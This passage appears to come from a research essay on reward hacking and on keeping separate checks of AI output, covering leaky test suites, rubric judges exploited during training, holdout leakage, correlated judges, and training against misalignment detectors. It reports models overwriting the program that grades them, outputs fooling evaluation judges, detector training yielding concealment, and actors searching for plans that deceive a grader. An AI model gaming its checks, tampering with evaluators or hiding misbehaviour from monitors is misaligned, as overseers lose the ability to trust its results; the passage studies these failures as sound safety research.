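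Redwood later described its first announcement as too positive. The comparison between $10,000 and $8 also exaggerates what the tools contributed, since people can look for failures without them. In a follow-up, the tools made the contractors only about twice as fast. However, the contractors could write any sentence they liked, including ones the language model would almost never produce. That made the test harder than necessary for a filter, though it is a fair test of a checker that will face a determined search.

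The project used a small model and few examples, and its researchers expected larger models to learn more from each example. But later results with image classifiers are similar, with adversarial training making them harder to fool but far from immune.

The choice of training examples also matters. Huang and colleagues trained their judge further on ordinary answers, and it became easier to exploit. Zhao and colleagues added examples of empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and it became much more resistant to the responses they had used in their attacks. Those responses included similar openings, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of exploit.

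### Repairs that can end

Redwood couldn't know when to stop, because a day without a new failure might only have meant that the contractors had missed one. Counterexample-guided program synthesis avoids this problem by requiring a formal specification of what the program should do and a complete checker, meaning one that finds an input on which the program breaks the specification whenever one exists.

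For example, someone might want a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as both and equal to one of them. The process begins with a single test, in which x is 3, y is 1 and the answer is 3:

1. The synthesiser proposes a program that returns x, which passes the test.
2. The checker finds that this fails when x is 0 and y is 1, and adds the case to the tests.
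3. The synthesiser proposes a program that returns x unless x is 0, in which case it returns y. This passes both tests.
4. The checker finds that it fails when x is 1 and y is 2, and adds this case too.
5. The synthesiser proposes a program that returns x if x is at least as large as y, and otherwise returns y.
6. The checker establishes that no input breaks the specification, and the process ends.

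The programs in steps 1 and 3 exploit the test suite, and each new test is a ban. After the first ban, the synthesiser moves to a close variant, as expected from the nearest unblocked strategy argument. But every counterexample permanently rules out at least the program that prompted it. If the synthesiser chooses from a finite number of programs, the process must therefore end, either with a program that meets the specification or with proof that none of them does. It usually takes far fewer rounds than there are programs, because each test rules out many at once.

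A complete checker has to cover every input. If x and y are each between 0 and 255, it can try all 65,536 pairs. For larger ranges, it can use a solver that analyses all inputs together, although this may take too long for complicated programs. If there are infinitely many possible programs, the process may also never end.

The checker can only find violations of the specification as written. If the author forgot to require that the result equal one of the inputs, a program that returns x + y would meet the specification for all pairs of non-negative numbers, and the checker would find no error. The process ensures that the program meets the full specification and not just the tests, but the specification may still fail to capture the intended property, as in the faulty Lean statements.

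### Spam filters and their senders

Nobody can write a formal specification of unwanted email, so a spam filter never reaches the last step of that process. When a filter learns to reject certain words, senders misspell them or add harmless ones, and the filter has to learn again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues formalised this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004).

In their model, each change to a message has a cost for the sender, and a message that gets through brings a benefit. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get the message past the filter. The filter's designer can work out these changes and adjust the filter to recognise messages that are likely to be disguised spam. In their experiments, a filter adjusted this way did much better than an ordinary one.

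The sender can then adapt to the adjusted filter, and this may continue indefinitely. A repair is still worth making if it raises the cost of getting through, because a sender has no reason to continue once the cheapest disguise costs more than a delivered message is worth. A generator in training has no such deterrent unless the builder adds one, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving away from its original behaviour.

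## Keeping a check that the generator never optimises against

A builder who has repaired a rule needs to know whether the repair worked. The acceptance rate can't settle this, because it rises when the generator improves and also when it finds the next exploit. The argument for keeping a separate check runs as follows:

1. The output rule accepts some outputs that lack the intended property.
2. A process that optimises for acceptance can make these outputs more common, because they count as much as good ones.
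3. The rule's own verdicts don't reveal the change, because the rule accepts the bad outputs.
4. A check that had no influence on the outputs, and that rejects many of the bad outputs the rule accepts, does reveal it.
5. A builder who wants to know whether accepted outputs have the intended property therefore needs such a check.

The fourth premise combines three kinds of separation. Signals are separate when nobody uses the check's verdicts to choose, guide or train the generator. Errors are separate when the check tends to reject what the rule wrongly accepts. Access is separate when the generator can't read or alter the check.

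A system can have some of these without the others. An exact copy of the training test suite has a separate signal but the same errors. Human readers make different errors from a test suite, but their signal isn't separate if the builder retrains the generator until they approve. Hidden tests lose their value if an agent can open the file containing them.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its hack rate reached 99.9%, and it solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Models in this set-up tried to overwrite the evaluator and failed, gave up for a while, and later succeeded. They did so most readily when honest work rarely earned a reward. Restricting access to the checker can be very effective. In another benchmark, tighter security around the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering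 the success rate.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove a version of the third premise for reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. Their training record contains every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step, but the checker's verdicts are its only information about correctness. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct response, so the only uncertainty is which accepted responses are correct.

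The proof compares two possible situations with the same checker, prompts, starting model and random numbers. In one, every response the checker accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong.

1. The runs start from the same model, so their records agree at the start.
2. If the records agree up to some step, both runs draw the same prompt and produce the same response.
3. The checker applies the same rule to the same text, so it gives the same verdict.
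4. The training algorithm receives nothing but that verdict, so it makes the same update in both runs, and the records still agree.

The records are therefore identical in both situations, so a monitor that computes an alarm from the record must raise it in both or in neither. If the monitor also uses randomness, it is exactly as likely to raise a false alarm when there are no accepted errors as it is to catch them when there are. Longer training and more detailed logs don't help. For a program that prints "Mr Feynman", the record would contain the program and its pass, but not whether the author wanted it to handle other names, because nothing in training depended on that.

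Swapping which accepted responses are correct and which are wrong also leaves the record unchanged. A monitor that labels a particular accepted response must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations, even if it knows that some errors exist. Any change to training that makes accepted errors rarer in one situation makes correct responses rarer in the other, so no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

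Developers commonly penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, which limits the damage from optimising against a filter. If the KL divergence between the original and trained models is K, the probability of an error that the filter accepts can change by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points when K is 0.02 nats. The penalty also limits improvement, because if training has made the model more accurate, it pulls the model back towards its earlier errors.

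The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every intended property, but they don't imply that every monitor fails. A builder who notices that most responses consist of a stock opening can recognise an exploit because they know, independently of the verdicts, that a stock opening doesn't answer a mathematics problem.

Dropping the assumption that the checker makes no false rejections wouldn't help the monitor, since even more situations would then fit the record. The assumption matters more for remedies. If the checker never rejects a correct response, then correct responses must become more common when accepted errors become rarer and the acceptance rate stays the same. If it does reject some, total correctness could still fall, because the correct responses it rejects might become rarer.

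Moya and colleagues also analyse when wrong responses that the checker accepts become dominant. In their simplest example, a model can give a correct response, a wrong one that the checker accepts, or one that it rejects. The reward strengthens each accepted response in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so the accepted wrong response gains on the correct one whenever it starts out more common. In a larger simulation, correctness fell throughout when half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. With 30% wrong, it rose and then fell, and with 10% it kept rising. The acceptance rate rose in all three cases, so the builder would have seen apparent progress each time.

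Audits remove the limit because each one establishes whether a particular accepted response is correct, which rules out every situation in which that response has a different label. If 17% of accepted programs are bad, as in the table of 1,000 programs, ten random audits have an 84% chance of including at least one bad program.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training. At each step, their method pushes the model away from accepted responses that an audit found to be wrong, after removing any part of the push that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising. Any probability the errors lose must therefore go to correct responses. Their theorem requires the audits to cover every accepted error the model might produce, and the push to outweigh the reward for those errors. If the builder audits a random quarter of accepted responses, counting each error found four times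 gives the right direction on average but makes individual updates noisier.

They tested this on the digit-replacement task, in which the checker looks only at the last pair of digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair but a wrong beginning, so a model could pass by copying it. They first trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers.

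| Training method | Correct answers to new prompts |
|---|---|
| Checker's verdicts only | 2.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers. Partial auditing worked well although it didn't meet the theorem's condition, probably because the errors were so alike that auditing a quarter of them was nearly as informative as auditing all of them. The audit labels were also exact, which human labels seldom are. Because these audits steer the generator, a builder would need separate audits to measure the result.

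### Patches that passed their tests

Research on automatic program repair went wrong because it lacked a separate check. In the early 2010s, the developers of three repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, reported patches as fixes because the patches had passed the test suite. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

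| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that did pass the tests | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop came from faults in the scripts that ran the tests. Some scripts checked only whether a program's exit code was normal and ignored its output. The second drop came from gaps in the tests. For every incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the fault.

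Most of the passing patches only removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or leaving a function early. A deletion passes if the tests barely use the deleted feature. Some deletions opened new security holes. To see how much the more elaborate searches contributed, the team built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, at least as many of each as any of the other three systems.

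The team also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and with extra tests that exposed its earlier mistakes. The better tests stopped the wrong patches, but GenProg didn't find correct ones, so it produced no patches. One possible reason is that its search space held few correct patches. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only three of those patches. Another possible reason is that the search had nothing to guide it. For most defects, the faulty program already passed every test but one, so a score that counted passed tests couldn't distinguish a nearly correct patch from a useless one.

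In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, pointed out that earlier evaluations had judged patches with the tests used to produce them, and so couldn't separate correct patches from overfitted ones. Smith and colleagues used an independent test suite instead. They found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. They also found that novice programmers overfitted, and that the tools did no worse.

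The overfitting rate depends on which defects are counted. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives rates of 92% to 98% for the systems that Qi and colleagues studied. Those figures seem to be the share of all defects that had no correct patch, including defects for which no patch passed. Among defects with a passing patch, the rate in the paper's table is 80% to 89%. The paper also cites a later study of two other benchmarks, which found that 73% to 81% of patches overfitted.

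Long and Rinard found that a search space typically contains at most one correct patch for a given defect, so a system that stops at the first passing patch will usually stop too early. Using information besides the tests helps. Prophet, which learned from patches written by people, produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. But *ComPass* (2026) still describes overfitting as a significant challenge for the field.

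### A panel that took no part in training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a held-back check throughout training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This checker was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

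Three stronger models from different companies judged the same answers against the same rubrics, but training never used their verdicts. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria the checker had just begun to credit were rejected by all three models.

| Checker used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
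| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

An audit before training would have suggested a much smaller problem. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini gave credit against the panel's majority verdict on only 10.3% of all criteria. The share measured during training has a different denominator, because it covers only new credits. That share could have risen because the model made more false gains or because it made fewer real ones. Both probably contributed, because the panel's scores levelled off while the checker's kept climbing.

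A separate medical benchmark supports the panel's verdict. When the model was trained with the weaker checker, its score on this benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger checker, the score was still rising at the end of training. The panel can still be wrong, since its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

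The panel and the training checker also shared one source of error, the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that when strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the better checker on 78.4% of prompts. Training had mostly made the answers more complete, while their factual accuracy, relevance and concision had declined. Even a panel that applied the rubric perfectly would have missed those declines.

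Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no panel. They had the model answer with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were for the model with and without it. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has learned to answer as if it could see the rubric. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

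The measure works only if the model writes better answers when it can see the rubric. That is an assumption about the task, and the measure would look the same if the assumption were false. The measure therefore does not contradict the theorems about the training record, even though it needs only the model and the rubrics.

### Leakage

A held-back check remains separate only as long as its results don't affect the generator. But developers usually look at the results and tend to keep the versions that do well, so the check influences the generator even though no training run used it.

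Suppose the check consists of n randomly chosen cases, and the developers want to know how far the measured score might be from the true score on all cases of that kind. If they settle on a generator before looking at any results, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the error exceeds e with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability d gives the bound

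e = √(ln(2/d) / (2n))

Now suppose that the developers first get k yes-or-no verdicts from the check, for example on whether each new version beats the last, and that they let each verdict influence what they try next. There are 2^k possible sequences of verdicts, so the process can end with at most 2^k different generators. For the bound to hold whichever one they end up with, it has to cover all of them at once, which multiplies the failure probability by 2^k. The bound becomes

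e = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

With 10,000 cases and a failure probability of 5%, it grows as follows:

| Verdicts seen (k) | Error bound, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 |

The developers would need about 198,000 cases to bring the bound back to 1.4 points after 100 verdicts. If they had chosen all 100 versions before seeing any verdict, the bound would be 2.0 points, because it would have to cover 100 generators rather than 2^100. Most of the increase in the bound comes from letting earlier verdicts influence later attempts.

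How much a check reveals also depends on the form of its verdict. An exact score on 10,000 cases can take 10,001 values, so it can reveal as much as about 13 yes-or-no verdicts. If the developers see the result for every case, the bound rises above 50 points and is too loose to be useful.

The bound describes the worst case, but a simple procedure can reach more than half of it. Suppose the check is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A developer submits 100 sets of random answers and learns only whether each set got more than half right. The developer flips every answer in the sets that didn't, then combines all 100 sets by majority vote. About 53% of the combined answers will be correct on these questions, although they are guesses and would be correct only 50% of the time on new ones.

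A check can also leak without revealing any verdicts, if its cases end up in the generator's training data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 after seeing the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. When another team trained the Qwen model with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, but the gains largely vanished on a newer set of problems. Researchers disagree about the cause, and memorisation is only one proposed explanation.

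In 2015, Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to make a held-back set last longer. Developers can access the held-back cases only through a program, which computes each score they request on both the training cases and the held-back cases. If the two scores differ by less than a certain margin, the program returns the training score, which reveals very little about the held-back cases. Otherwise, it returns the held-back score with random noise added. The margin is also noisy, so the developers can't work out exactly where it lies. The set remains usable for a very large number of requests, provided that few of them produce a difference larger than the margin.

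This protects against overfitting to particular cases but not against faults in the rule. If the same faulty checker scores both sets, an exploit will score equally well on each, so comparing the scores won't reveal it.

In practice, overfitting to a held-back set is often milder than the bound allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the classifiers that did best on the old images also tended to do best on the new ones. Gains on the old images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones, whereas overfitting should have made them smaller. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined over 100 machine-learning competitions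 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One likely reason is that people don't rely only on the last result to decide what to try next, so they explore far fewer than 2^k possibilities. Automated searches may not be as safe, because a program that queries the check thousands of times a day and keeps whatever raises the score behaves much more like the developer with the random answers.

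### Checks that make the same mistakes

Even a check that has leaked nothing can fail if it makes the same mistakes as the rule. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

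The average correlation r between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges would never raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6 independent votes, if the correlation stayed the same. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of pairs, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other data sets, the nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

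These figures may overstate the problem for output rules. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so when nine models reject the majority's answer, they may share a defensible reading rather than a mistake. The judges also weren't checking outputs from a generator that had optimised against one of them.

Evidence from training, however, points to the same conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues classified by cause 53,447 criteria that two checkers had wrongly credited. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion; in 35%, the checker credited something the answer never stated; and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a loose match to the topic. The proportions were almost the same for both checkers, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against judges that reason before deciding learned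 to write outputs that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation. The models' win rate on a creative-writing benchmark reached 89.6%.

Shared errors make a second check less useful, but it can still help. Suppose that after training, all of a generator's bad programs pass the tests, while a second check accepts 95% of the good programs and half of the bad ones. Passing the second check still multiplies the odds that a program is good by 1.9, down from 19 originally, whereas passing the tests no longer raises those odds.

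Adding more judges of the same kind gains little. In Kohli's data, five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine. A different kind of check is a better choice, because running a program or measuring a molecule in a laboratory fails for different reasons than a language model reading a text. A builder can estimate how much the errors of two checks overlap by having people label a sample of outputs that the first check accepted, then counting how many of the bad ones the second check rejects.

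### When checking is harder than generating

Another objection is that the argument for separation depends on the outputs being practical to check. Checking is often easier than generating, but not always. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Likewise, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

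Defenders of separation reply that a checker doesn't need to judge every possible output. It can require evidence, such as the two primes or a proof that the program stops, and reject anything without it, including some correct outputs. This works when the evidence is easy to check, but often there is no such evidence that a fault is absent. Anyone can confirm a security flaw once somebody has pointed it out, whereas confirming that a large program has no flaws requires a search of the whole program or a formal proof. A generator that optimises for approval needs only one flaw that the checker overlooks. Fixing each reported flaw until the reports stop doesn't show that none remain, as Redwood found with its classifier.

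People disagree about how often this matters. Optimists point out that buyers and managers routinely judge work they couldn't have done themselves, and ask for an example of a flaw that a competent person couldn't recognise even when shown it. Sceptics answer that people would mostly miss such flaws even if they were common, so a lack of examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements that support the sceptics, at least for language models that check answers without a reference solution. One such checker rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the generator became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A held-back check of this kind can therefore get worse without any leakage, because the generator has improved.

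An automated judge can't fully replace human audits when it is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, in this case, statistical corrections to the judge's verdicts can at most halve the number of trustworthy labels an evaluation needs.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters external to a language model fail in the worst case. This result doesn't establish how often a given check would fail on the outputs of the particular generator a builder is working with.

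## Deciding whether a failed check may steer the generator

When a model fails a held-back check, its developers can discard it and train another one differently. Or they can add a penalty for failing the check to the training objective, so that training removes the failure. Both options use the check's result, but only the penalty uses it to shape the model during training.

### Discarding failures or penalising them

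AI safety researchers have debated this choice using a numerical example. In it, developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims they intended, but only 10% of the ideas produce one. They have a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to get round, because a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass and leave it misaligned. Any aligned model that fails is likewise a small change away from an aligned one that passes.

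Suppose the developers pick ideas at random, train a model with each one and discard every model that fails. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. Half of the passing models are therefore aligned, and the developers have to train about 5.6 models for each pass. This is ordinary filtering with whole models as the outputs, so Bayes' rule applies as it did to the programs.

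A misaligned model needs only a small change to pass the check. If the developers penalise failure during training, they will probably produce that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the share of passing models that are aligned stays at 10%.

The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions, because each passing model is a random draw from the models that would pass. The 10% is an intuition, as the example's author acknowledges, since nobody can be sure how a penalty will change the path of training. But the developers clearly can't apply the 50% to penalised models, because training no longer draws at random.

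The same author illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test people by asking them to translate one sentence. One stops strangers in the street, and the first stranger who can translate the sentence does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, so the next person to walk past looks up the translation. The test is equally hard in both cases, but the poster gives people who don't speak French a reason to pass it.

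The example was a response to the view that developers who detect misalignment can only stop developing AI or train against the detector. Discarding models that fail is a third option, but how much it helps depends on how many ideas work and how well the detector separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, so about 2% of passing models are aligned.

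Several weak tests could make up for the lack of a strong one if their errors were independent. Seven tests of this quality would multiply the odds by 2^7, or 128, and 56% of the models that passed all seven would be aligned. But if an aligned model has a 90% chance of passing each test and a misaligned one has a 45% chance, the developers would need to train about 118 models to get one that passes all seven. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which suggests that the errors of real tests would also overlap a great deal.

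### Ideas that fail together

The 50% figure also depends on each idea succeeding or failing independently of the others. Critics consider this assumption very unrealistic. The same community of researchers usually produces all the ideas, and many differ only in a few settings, so they may mostly work or mostly fail together.

The table shows the effect with the original test. Each figure is the probability that the first model to pass is aligned. In every column, 10% of ideas work on average. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. In the last column, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do.

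| First model to pass | Independent ideas | A fifth work or none do | All work or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2nd | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 6th | 50% | 34% | under 0.01% |
| 11th | 50% | 19% | under 0.01% |
| Average if developers continue until one passes | 50% | 35% | 10% |

When the ideas on a list either all work or all fail, developers who keep trying until something passes do no better than those who penalise failure. Each failure is evidence that the whole list is bad, as were the repeated failures on Rao and colleagues' mathematics problems. In the case shown in the last column, developers should trust a model that passes at the first attempt and otherwise look for a new approach.

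The example's author accepts that ideas may be correlated, but replies that selection matters only when some ideas work and others don't. If none work, no way of choosing will help. Even if alignment is easy, some ideas will probably fail, so a test is still useful.

### Learning from failures

Discarding a model also wastes information if the developers then return to the same list of training ideas without using what the failure showed. A critic of the example argues that developers should use their tests to identify bad training ideas, which the critic says is always better than just discarding models until one passes.

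Suppose the list has ten ideas, one of which always produces an aligned model while the other nine never do. If the developers drop each idea that produces a failing model, 61% of the models they accept will be aligned, and they will train 4.4 models on average. They could also train four models with each idea and choose the idea with the most passes. If the test's errors are independent from one model to the next, this identifies the good idea about 97% of the time. It requires training 40 models, which is practical for small models but hardly for the largest. Independence matters because if a bad idea reliably produces models that can fool the test, all four of its models would pass.

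Developers already learn from failures in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

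OpenAI kept the model, and people used the failures to decide how to develop it further, which is neither of the options in the example. The new evaluations can show whether the known failures are gone. They are weaker evidence about other failures, because the developers built them around the failures they had seen and then worked to eliminate those. Letting each result guide the next attempt also causes some leakage.

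Cost limits all of these strategies. If a developer can afford to train only one model and will use it whatever the test shows, the test has no effect, and the chance of an aligned model is 10%. If the developer can train up to three models and uses the last one if none passes, the chance is 23%. With up to ten, it is 43%. When attempts are scarce, raising the share of models that are aligned in the first place can therefore matter more than preserving a good test.

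### When a penalty can be better

This is the main argument for training on a test. Bayes' rule for the odds that a passing model is aligned is

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

A penalty can change every quantity on the right-hand side. If it makes the test less informative but makes aligned models much more common, the developers may still be better off. The first two rows of the table are the original example, and the others are further hypothetical cases.

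| Effect of training | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among passing models | Models per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Penalty only teaches models to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Penalty makes many more models aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| Penalty helps somewhat and the test keeps some value | 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% | 2.1 |
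| Penalty makes it harder for aligned models to pass | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% | 1.1 |

In the third row, everything passes, so the test is useless as a measurement, but the developers have a better chance of an aligned model at less than a fifth of the cost. A penalty that destroys all of the test's value beats discarding only if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%.

The last row could arise if the test counted how many mistakes a model admits. A mostly aligned model with a few faults would have to correct all of them to pass, while a misaligned model could pass by admitting nothing. Choosing models that pass would then be worse than choosing at random.

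Whether a penalty makes aligned models more common may depend on when developers apply it. A weak model may be unable to pass some tests without having the property they measure, just as some tests of good behaviour work on children but not on adults. If a model's values also become hard to change later, early pressure to pass could give it lasting good values. A penalty added late might only teach a misaligned model to hide its aims. The same reasoning suggests testing models early, because a capable model may be able to get round a test at the end of training even if nobody trained it to. These are conjectures about how values form in training, and the argument's author offers no experiments to support them.

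The original example infers the 10% from the closeness of failing and passing misaligned models, but closeness alone doesn't determine where training ends up. A penalty of 1 unit will change little if the rest of the training objective favours the failing version by 10 units, but it could be enough to make a misaligned model pass if the rest of the objective hardly favours either version. The result also depends on whether an aligned model is nearby, and on whether the penalty favours the aligned model or the misaligned one.

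Moya and colleagues' audits and Helff and colleagues' renaming check clearly worked better as part of training. Both identified the fault exactly, so a slightly altered version of the same shortcut would still have failed. A test for alignment does not guarantee this. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against detectors of misbehaviour produced better behaviour, but OpenAI found that it produced concealment.

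Discarding is therefore better when the test separates good models from bad ones fairly well but a bad model could easily learn to pass it. Discarding also requires that some of the available ideas work, that they don't all fail together, and that the developers can make several attempts. A penalty is better when passing the test nearly guarantees the intended property, or when few attempts are possible and there is good reason to think that training on the test improves the model itself. Developers who choose the penalty need another check, kept out of training, to measure the result.

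### Agents that aim at a grader's approval

So far the generator has been something that training or selection acts on. The problem changes if the generator is an agent that makes plans to pursue its own aims.

Some proposals for safe AI divide an agent into an actor, which suggests plans, and a grader, which is a checker that scores them. The designers train the actor to suggest whatever the grader will score most highly. According to an influential argument in AI safety, this design is self-defeating. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many each plan will produce.

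1. If the training succeeds, the actor's aim is a high rating, and diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting one.
2. The grader greatly overrates some plans, because nobody can build one that judges every possible plan correctly.
3. An actor that searches widely enough will find such plans, and they will have higher ratings than any plan that really produces many diamonds.
4. The actor will prefer them, because a high rating is what it is looking for.

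The argument compares two ways for a mother to raise a son who has been misbehaving at school. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to want whatever she would rate most highly. At first, he studies either way. But suppose she is attracted to the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans involving that teacher a little too highly. As the son who wants high ratings comes to understand her better, he studies less and spends more time near the gym teacher. If he became far more intelligent than her, he might find a speech that persuaded her to approve of anything. The son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for one.

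Separating the actor from the grader doesn't help by itself, because the actor then searches for plans that mislead the grader. The problem seems just as hard for a simple goal like diamonds as for a complicated one. Adding more graders doesn't change what the actor is searching for, and it can give little protection, since a single set of changes could fool twelve image classifiers. Improving the actor and grader together may not keep the grader ahead either. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, but the argument's author replies that this advantage can disappear when the actor chooses its plans to deceive the grader.

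Many agents use ratings without searching for whatever would get the highest possible rating. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grader in this way. The argument is about agents that care mainly or only about the rating. Its author recommends building agents that care about the diamonds themselves. Such an agent would try to avoid plans that exploit errors in its own estimates, because those plans would leave it with fewer diamonds.

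### Two replies to the argument

One critic agrees that the danger is real but questions whether the alternative avoids it, since the process of giving an agent the right values can also go wrong. The mother might end up with a son who loves challenges, takes ever harder courses and gets worse marks. Designers who reward an agent for making diamonds may mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds, and so teach it to value pictures. The agent would then pursue the wrong thing as determinedly as the actor pursues ratings. A fair comparison must include both the risk of a fooled grader and the risk of slightly wrong values.

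The same critic argues that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its remaining errors. A grader that sees the actor's reasoning and training history, as well as the finished plan, would be harder to mislead. It could also reject any plan that would make the actor more intelligent without a matching improvement in the grader. An agent that considers only two or three plans isn't necessarily safe, because its safety then depends on the process that generated them.

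The author answers that values don't need to be perfect either. An agent with roughly right values doesn't look for the cases where they go wrong, but an actor that wants ratings does. The critic replies that the agent doesn't need to look, because an agent that values pictures of diamonds will optimise for pictures.

A second critic thinks the argument applies only to simple graders that never change, ignore whether a plan seems suspicious, and rate an enormous range of plans. This critic also says the argument is about agents that make a high rating their goal, which is easy to confuse with merely selecting plans by a rating. People generally choose plans that feel like good ideas, so in a sense their brains always select plans by a rating, but only some people, such as committed hedonists, make the good feeling itself their goal.

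The second critic also notes that the conflict between designer and agent remains even when the agent values diamonds directly, because the agent may understand diamonds differently from the designer. The agent may find what it considers a clever new way of making diamonds, and the designer may see it as exploiting a loophole. After further discussion, the author and this critic attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing, and the author added the definition that limits the argument to agents for which the rating is the main or only goal.

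The replies weaken the claim that the design is bound to fail, but they don't show that a separate grader is protection in itself. They hold only if the grader keeps resisting whatever exploits the actor can find, which is difficult for the same reasons that adversarial examples are hard to eliminate. The alternative requires a reliable way to give an agent particular values, and the argument's author doesn't claim to know how to do that perfectly.

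### Filters that the generator isn't trying to pass

A filter can use the same grader without creating this conflict, because the danger comes from searching for outputs that the grader rates highly.

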